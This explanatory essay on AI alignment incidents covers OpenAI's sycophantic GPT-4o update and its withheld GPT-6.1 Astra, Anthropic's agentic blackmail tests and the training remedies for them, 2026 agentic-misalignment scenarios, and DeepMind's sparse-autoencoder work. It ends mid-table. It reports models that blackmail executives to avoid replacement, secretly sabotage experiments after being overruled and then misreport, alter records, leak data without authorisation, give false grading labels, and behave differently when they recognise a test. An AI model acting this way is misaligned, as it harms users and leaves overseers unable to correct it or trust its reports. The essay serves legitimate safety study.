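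A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measured this recognition by reading the models' written reasoning and by asking them directly. When asked, the original model classed nearly every scenario as a test, but on one benchmark its written reasoning mentioned the possibility in only 6% to 23% of episodes. Asking may suggest the idea to the model, so the first result could be an overestimate. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model has failed to recognise a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

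Examining activations could avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't require the model to misbehave during testing. Anthropic's probes worked without knowledge of the trigger, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to a sleeper agent's trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor. Researchers developed both methods on models with planted backdoors. The models that MacDiarmid's team produced would be a harder and more realistic test, since they still misbehaved on agent tasks after chat training even though nobody had designed a trigger.

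## OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025 and the model it held back in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it four days later. The problem arose without anyone attacking the model or planting a fault in it, and OpenAI missed it because none of its release tests measured flattery. In September 2026 the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Both times OpenAI tightened its conditions for release but kept its basic method of training models by reward.

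### Why rewarding approval can produce flattery

Sycophancy in an AI model means telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in the people who rate a model, so that its answers look better without being better. This doesn't require intent. People sometimes prefer praise to honest criticism, and if they rate the praise higher, RLHF makes praise more likely, which is a wrong-target failure.

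OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets. With only two signals, the total reward R could be:

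R = (1 − w) × m + w × u

Here m is the score from the main reward signal, u is the score from user feedback, and w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose an honest answer has m = 0.8 and u = 0.5, while a flattering answer has m = 0.6 and u = 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
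| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two training changes each add 10 points to the weight on user feedback, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. A developer who tests each change separately won't see the problem. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI thinks something similar happened to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using at the time.

### What the tests missed

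OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which it published within days of withdrawing the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

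The company called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weights or reports that OpenAI retrained the model with one of the changes left out, which would have shown how much each contributed.

Before release, the update went through automatic tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, hands-on testing by staff, and a trial with a small number of users. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI models, estimates that these checks produce hundreds of signals. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious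 users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI then had to weigh the good scores against the testers' unease. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could hardly have detected this fault, since a sycophantic model is trained to win approval. Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance that the update was seriously sycophantic, and that users would approve of a sound update 80% of the time and a sycophantic one 85% of the time. Their approval would then have raised the probability of sycophancy only to about 11%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 50% of sycophantic ones, their unease would have raised it further, to about 37%. That would have justified at least a short delay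 to find out what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. To reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

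About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update could affect many people in even a few days. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It admitted paying too little attention to how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. Until then it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It was vaguer about training, saying it would refine its "core training techniques" to steer the model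 away from sycophancy and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

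*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, describes the decision as a delay and reports Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. This may be another case of training for the wrong target. A model rewarded for finishing tasks can learn to avoid stopping to ask for permission or admitting that part of a task isn't done. OpenAI would have to compare models trained with different rewards to find out whether this was the cause.

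The decision suggests that OpenAI's 2025 promises had some effect. Under the old process, a poor result for deception would probably not have blocked a release by itself, but this time it was one of two stated reasons for holding back a flagship model. OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had escaped containment that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another had accessed an Australian health database. The company had paused some of its most advanced training the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company that cared mainly about its reputation might have made the same choice, so the decision is only moderate evidence that the new rules would hold when OpenAI is under less pressure.

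### New conditions for training and release

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

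This moves part of the decision from the release of a model to its training, which makes sense if a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. A safety case also requires the developer to state why the model is safe and give evidence for each step of the argument, whereas in April 2025 an update could go out because no test had found a serious fault. Someone reviewing a claim that GPT-4o gave users sound personal advice would have noticed that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the danger and including it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

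In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. The safeguards for staff use fill a gap in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, whose processes applied to publicly released models but only in some cases to models used inside the company.

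OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a wider range of evidence than the company relied on in 2025. Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and use, simulates how they would behave after release, and has auditors try to make them misbehave. The company also discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether models recognise that they are being tested. Such auditing would have been more likely to reveal GPT-4o's flattery than another coding or maths test.

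### Whether OpenAI was right to keep the method

The best argument for OpenAI's response in 2025 is that the previous version of GPT-4o behaved better. OpenAI had also trained that version with rewards, so the comparison is evidence against the changes in the update but only weak evidence against RLHF as a whole. RLHF had also made chatbots usable, and OpenAI had no proven replacement. Restoring the old version stopped most of the harm within days, whereas a new training method would have taken far longer and might have had worse faults.

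The case against the thumbs-up signal is much stronger. OpenAI's explanation implies that user feedback pushed the model toward flattery and that another signal had to counteract it. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help, because some people will regret following bad advice. But a person can be happy for months with an assistant that always agrees, particularly if they never find out that it was wrong. Before using the thumbs-up signal again, OpenAI should have had to show that training with it didn't make the model more sycophantic. A promise to test the finished model for sycophancy is weaker, since the model may flatter people in ways the test doesn't cover.

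Tighter release conditions have a similar limit. They stop a bad model from reaching the public, but they don't explain why training produced it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warns that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the underlying problem in place. He wants evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests. The experiments with hidden backdoors and emergent misalignment give good reason to take his warning seriously.

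Repeated attempts make it more likely that a faulty model will pass the release tests. Suppose a company makes several versions of a model with the same underlying fault, and each has a 20% chance of passing. After three independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 49%. The company can reduce this risk by holding back some tests so that nobody uses them to guide training, and by finding the cause of the first failure before it tries again.

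OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The release means the company judged the new model safe enough, but that judgement could rest on better training, stronger safeguards around the model, or both. To show that the training had fixed the problem, OpenAI would need to compare the scores of GPT-6.2, GPT-6.1 and the model before them on the two failed tests, and then on new tests not used in training. The earliest model's scores matter because an improvement over GPT-6.1 might only be a return to the previous level. OpenAI would also need to report what it had changed.

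### What outsiders cannot check

The Journal's report didn't name the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Barez noted at the time that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it means for a model to stay within its scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold the model back and compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the tests, the scores and the pass mark, a reader can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous or only slightly worse than a model already on sale.

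OpenAI also sets the requirements its models must meet, and it can change them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company called its original Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves. It had written most of those rules in 2023, so a revision was reasonable. But a company under commercial pressure could also loosen its rules, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a revision was justified unless the company published the old and new requirements with its reasons.

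Some of this secrecy is justified. If OpenAI published every test, developers could train on them and models might learn to recognise them. An independent assessor could see the tests in confidence and confirm the results, which would also answer Barez's objection that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, wants governments to go further and set enforceable limits. OpenAI has announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. An assessor of GPT-6.2 Astra could begin by rerunning the two tests its predecessor failed.

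## Claude and the blackmail tests: chat-based training did not carry over to agents

OpenAI published little about what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic has described one of its own failures in much more detail. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude often resorted to blackmail in a staged test of its behavior as an agent. Within months a newer Claude scored almost perfectly on an expanded version of the test, but Anthropic had trained that model on very similar scenarios. The company has since explained why it prefers other remedies, and newer tests have found other faults.

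### The tests of 2025

In the main scenario, a model works as "Alex", an assistant that reads all the email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that favours the new strategy, and that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail would look like the only way to protect the goal. For example, Kyle's colleagues have already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive is out of reach.

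Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models blackmailed him much less often. GPT-4o's rate was 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0% until the researchers added a little to the prompt, which raised it to 12%.

The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. When the model faced replacement by a system with the same goals, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. In another scenario, the model's job was safe but its goal conflicted with the company's, and it could leak a military contractor's plans to a rival. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone and there was only one leak, so the models weren't misusing every secret they came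 across.

Directly telling Opus 4 not to blackmail or leak helped only partly. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks fell from 96% to 75%.

Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make Opus 4 and an older Claude model misbehave, so the 96% does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case. The emails also put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have suggested blackmail to the models. But the result is strong evidence against the claim that safety training had taught these models never to do such things. Models that would normally refuse a user's harmful request chose to do harm themselves when they worked as agents, so the training had failed to carry over.

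### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training in skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude used no tools, so when acting as an agent, Claude may have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training. The pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI systems, and Claude may have treated the emails as the start of another such story.

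Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI system a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than it had shaped the model as a whole. The model still misbehaved quite often when the system was called Claude, so this can't be the full explanation.

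They also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was written to target blackmail, and the later training stayed the same, but the model misbehaved significantly less. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to ordinary safety-training chats. The users' requests didn't change and the tools were never useful, yet the model improved faster on the staged dilemmas. The effect was small, but because only the setting had changed, it is good evidence that chat-based training left a gap in how the model behaved as an agent.

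The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. Kutasov and colleagues found that models kept improving during reinforcement learning. More training should have made them worse if the rewards were at fault, so this finding counts against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence against the second, because this run used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness and left out most of the skills training under suspicion. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect tasks and one without, would have been a more direct test, and Kutasov and colleagues recommend this kind of test for such problems. The success of a remedy doesn't settle the matter either, since good examples might correct bad behavior whatever its cause.

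### The remedies

The researchers first trained Claude on situations like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant rejected the unethical option and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little, even though the scenarios were very similar to the test. Choosing responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model's scores were also a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such a dilemma.

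Next, the researchers improved the responses by giving Claude an extra instruction while it wrote them, for example to be open about its actions, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The new responses more often explained why the bad option was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had tended to ignore that option.

The researchers then tried training examples quite unlike the test. In these, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gives a careful answer that follows its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The constitution is a different document from the lists behind Anthropic's classifiers. Finally, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote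 it.

| Added training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 22% | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with the ethical reasoning explained | 22% | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 22% | 19% |
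| Documents and stories about good conduct | 65% | 19% |

The first five rows give Sonnet 4's average over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers blackmail alone and comes from a separate experiment, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

The advice set consisted entirely of chats, yet it corrected Claude's behaviour as an agent with about a twenty-eighth of the data that the similar dilemmas needed. The old training must therefore have failed partly because of its content, not only because it was chat. Kutasov and colleagues think examples of good behaviour are often not enough unless the model also learns the reasons. The 19% in the fifth row supports this, since answers to the same dilemmas did almost no good without the final rewriting.

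For the last row, Claude wrote stories about admirable AI systems, along with documents discussing its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The researchers trained a model on these before its chat training. Blackmail kept falling as they added documents, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that gave better answers to open questions about the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. They still hadn't fully learned what the documents taught, since they answered questions about their own beliefs differently from questions about Claude's.

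### Why training on the test is risky

Training on dilemmas similar to the staged ones lowered misbehaviour in the staged dilemmas, but not on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which another model probes for bad behaviour across many simulated situations. The model trained on the advice set had the best overall score of the experimental models on this broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it can remove the warning of a fault while leaving most of the fault in place.

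Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the method.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. That is reasonable when the test covers nearly the whole problem. The blackmail test only samples a much wider problem, and nobody can list every situation in which an agent might do harm. But a developer can easily misjudge how narrow a problem is.

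Keeping a test out of the training data doesn't fully prevent overfitting to it. The researchers compared many versions of their training data on the same three tests, so they could end up choosing data that fits those tests even if the model never trained on them. The broader assessment partly guards against this, and new scenarios would do so better.

### New failures in 2026

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the original tests, looked for such scenarios. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they put 14 models from six companies into new simulated jobs. An AI auditor played the other people and supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers then read the transcripts for signs of trouble and described four failures.

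Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on a fictional research project at Google DeepMind, objected to an experiment because it believed the experiment would stop another model from withdrawing consent to its training. After the project lead overruled it, Gemini secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had run normally. It admitted this only when she asked direct questions.

In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing startup mislead investors and remove a $35,000 payment to himself from the company's records. In others it refused, or used the founder's laptop to warn the investors. Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure too, because the model took an irreversible step based on private information when it could have stopped helping.

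Claude Opus 4.5, placed in a fictional version of Anthropic, concluded that the company had published a misleading safety result. After management told it to drop the matter, Claude gave a frightened employee the evidence and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies.

The remaining failure occurred when models graded other models. A model had refused its operator on ethical grounds, and several Claude models were asked whether it had obeyed. When told in the prompt that an honest label would help train such refusals away, the graders often gave a false one.

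The researchers ran each model 20 times on three of the scenarios and collected 90 labels per model for the fourth. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised interference | Altered records to hide fraud | Sent out confidential information | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62.2% |
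| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14.4% |

Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of behaving well in all twenty. Opus 4.5's coaching of the employee also worried the researchers, but the table leaves it out because they had no reliable automatic way to score it.

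A more serious warning from Lynch and colleagues is that they were looking for failures and adjusted each scenario until some model failed in an interesting way. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for the labelling test they chose transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to defend. A low failure rate for another company's model may only mean that nobody searched for its particular weakness.

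The labelling result is the best supported of the four because the researchers could change one sentence and keep everything else the same. Opus 4.8 gave false labels 74.4% of the time when honest labels would discourage refusals, and 3.3% of the time when the prompt reversed that consequence. With a stricter definition of obedience, 92.2% of its labels were correct. False labels matter outside the test because developers use models as judges in both training and evaluation. Anthropic, for example, used Sonnet 4.5 as the grader in its automated assessment of Haiku 4.5.

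In several of these cases the model acted on an ethical objection, so teaching Claude to reason about ethics may also have made it readier to act on its own judgement, although under its constitution it should raise concerns or decline instead. Lynch and colleagues didn't test this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the worst record for secret sabotage, so Anthropic's method can't be the only cause. Without an older Claude for comparison, nobody can tell whether the revised training made these failures more or less common, so it would help to run Opus 4 through the same scenarios.

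### What a perfect score was worth

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from an expanded version of the old tests. Taken at face value, this puts the true rate on such prompts below about 0.014%, with 95% confidence. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for bias if the model has trained on similar scenarios or behaves better because it recognises a test.

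In a set of 100 staged dilemmas much like its training data, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test. Fortune (2025) quotes it telling one evaluator "I think you're testing me", and reports that such behaviour appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Training on thousands of staged dilemmas may have contributed to this, though Anthropic hasn't shown that it did.

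An earlier result had suggested that a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. But what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour, so researchers later tried to change test recognition directly.

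They did this by weakening patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activations that seemed to represent fiction or testing. On the 100 staged dilemmas, misbehaviour rose from zero to at most 8% or 9%, depending on the pattern, while weakening random patterns had no such effect. Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same dilemmas. On a test of research sabotage, the rate rose to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40%. On a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero.

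Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the original blackmail scenario. Patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" were active in Sonnet 4.5 before it had written anything. When these and related patterns were switched off, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs, about 7%, and that the share of runs in which the model said it recognised a test fell from 71% to 3%.

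The perfect score was therefore too good, but most of the improvement on these scenarios seems to have been real. Seven percent is far below the 79% that Sonnet 4 scored in 2025, even allowing for differences between the experiments. Switching off part of a model's activity may also impair its reasoning, so some of the 7% could be a side effect. The score gave much less reason to expect good behaviour in situations unlike these, where Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its successors.

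Anthropic soon drew a similar conclusion and left the full results of the old tests out of its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* because Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them. The company said good results wouldn't provide much assurance, but bad ones would have been concerning. Bayes' rule supports treating the two differently. If a sound model passes 99% of the time and an unsound one that recognises the test passes 90% of the time, a pass raises a 50% belief that the model is sound to only about 52%, while a failure lowers it to about 9%.

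The old test has also lost value because it is public. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that the blackmail scenario wasn't in the pretraining data of Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, since both were pretrained before Anthropic described it online. Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to build fixed, shared versions of the new scenarios to allow fairer comparisons between companies, but those would also lose value once they entered training data.

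## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a method set aside with reasons given

Anthropic's researchers wanted to learn whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised tests, so they had to find the patterns in its activations that represented testing. In 2024 many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would make such searches routine. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of that year on SAEs, then announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

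SAEs are used to inspect models rather than train them, so nobody was relying on them to make a chatbot behave well. The decision to set them aside is still a useful comparison with the other cases because the team published its evidence, its reasons for stopping and the uses it meant to keep.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model's activations for a single token can consist of several thousand numbers. The units that produce them, called neurons, often seem to have no single meaning. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

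An SAE tries to separate these concepts again. It is a small neural network that turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from the few entries that aren't zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises, which in outline is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

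Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises rebuilding errors, the second penalises using many entries of z at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, usually with help from another language model.

Researchers don't have to specify which concepts an SAE should look for, which was much of its appeal for safety. If the features were complete and accurate, researchers could search them for deception or a hidden goal that they hadn't thought to test for. Features also seemed to offer a way to control models. agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, which then talked about the bridge constantly. But nobody has a list of a model's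 true concepts to compare the features with, so it was hard to know how good SAEs were.

### The test against a linear probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They therefore looked for a practical task with an objective score and a simple baseline for comparison. Ideally the SAE would outperform the baseline, but the team would also have been encouraged if it had come close while working in a clearly different way.

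The team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples, and compared them with a linear probe trained directly on the activations. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may rely on accidental differences between harmful and harmless training prompts. The team predicted that a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features would avoid this and work better on new prompts.

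The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. The main test used 3,850 unfamiliar prompts from different collections. Some contained jailbreaks that were absent from the training set, and others looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the main words in an alarming sentence.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

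The team then checked whether its choice of training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The SAEs had been trained on general text rather than the model's own conversations, so the team retrained them on chat data in several ways. This closed only about half the gap, and the methods differed little in their results.

To help locate the fault, the researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs narrowed the second gap to 0.039. The SAEs were evidently discarding some of the information that probes need for unfamiliar prompts.

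The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe benefited from a correction to the data that the team had made with an SAE's help. While inspecting the SAE's features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. They might have found the flaw another way, but they doubted they would have noticed it using linear probes alone.

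Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the result explained little. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or these SAEs may have missed the right concepts, which better training could fix.

### Why the team stopped

The team called its own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It changed course because other studies had similar findings.

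Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions with little data, uneven classes or wrong labels. They measured whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's existing methods improves results when the researcher uses whichever method does best on validation data. This is a fairer test than comparing average performance, because a method that is weaker on average can still be useful if it succeeds where the others fail. Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered overall accuracy. Adding them brought no meaningful gain under the harder conditions either.

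*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could use features to detect a concept or to steer a model into writing about it, with 500 concepts for each set of activations. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Another study had found them worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model.

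Several weak results can together justify a decision that none of them would justify alone. As an invented example, suppose the team began with 50% confidence that SAEs were a big step forward, and that any one test would come out negative 60% of the time if they were and 90% of the time if they weren't. One negative result would lower that confidence to 40%, and four independent ones would lower it to about 16%.

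The results were not fully independent. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the Kantamneni study, which covered 113 tasks, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the one on removing knowledge. The DeepMind, Kantamneni and Wu studies also all used SAEs that DeepMind had released for its Gemma models, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected all three. This is less likely because Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. The DeepMind team also argued that if SAEs were as useful as people had hoped, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a task where they beat simple methods.

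Smith and colleagues would still use SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour and find faults in datasets, and they thought others should study what limits SAEs. They would return to the research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. One of these problems is feature absorption, where a general feature fails to respond in some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. A new design, the Matryoshka SAE, had already reduced it.

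Redwood Research did not name any such conditions when it publicly corrected its account of the injury classifier. DeepMind's conditions are better than none, but people could disagree about whether "significant progress" has happened. A target score on the harmful-intent test would have been easier to check.

### Regret about the measurements

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a wider change of strategy. The team had given up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work on narrower safety problems where it could measure progress. It also said it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research. It had judged progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became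 useful, or what a slightly smaller error made possible.

This resembles a wrong-target failure in training, except that the researchers were the ones following the wrong score. Smith and colleagues had described an extreme case in which another common measure, the average clarity of the features, misleads. An SAE could have a huge number of features that each recognise one pair of words, plus a few unclear ones that rebuild the activations. Such an SAE would have excellent average clarity while explaining almost nothing.

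*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later used simple baselines to test the measures used to evaluate SAEs. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were constrained to random values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
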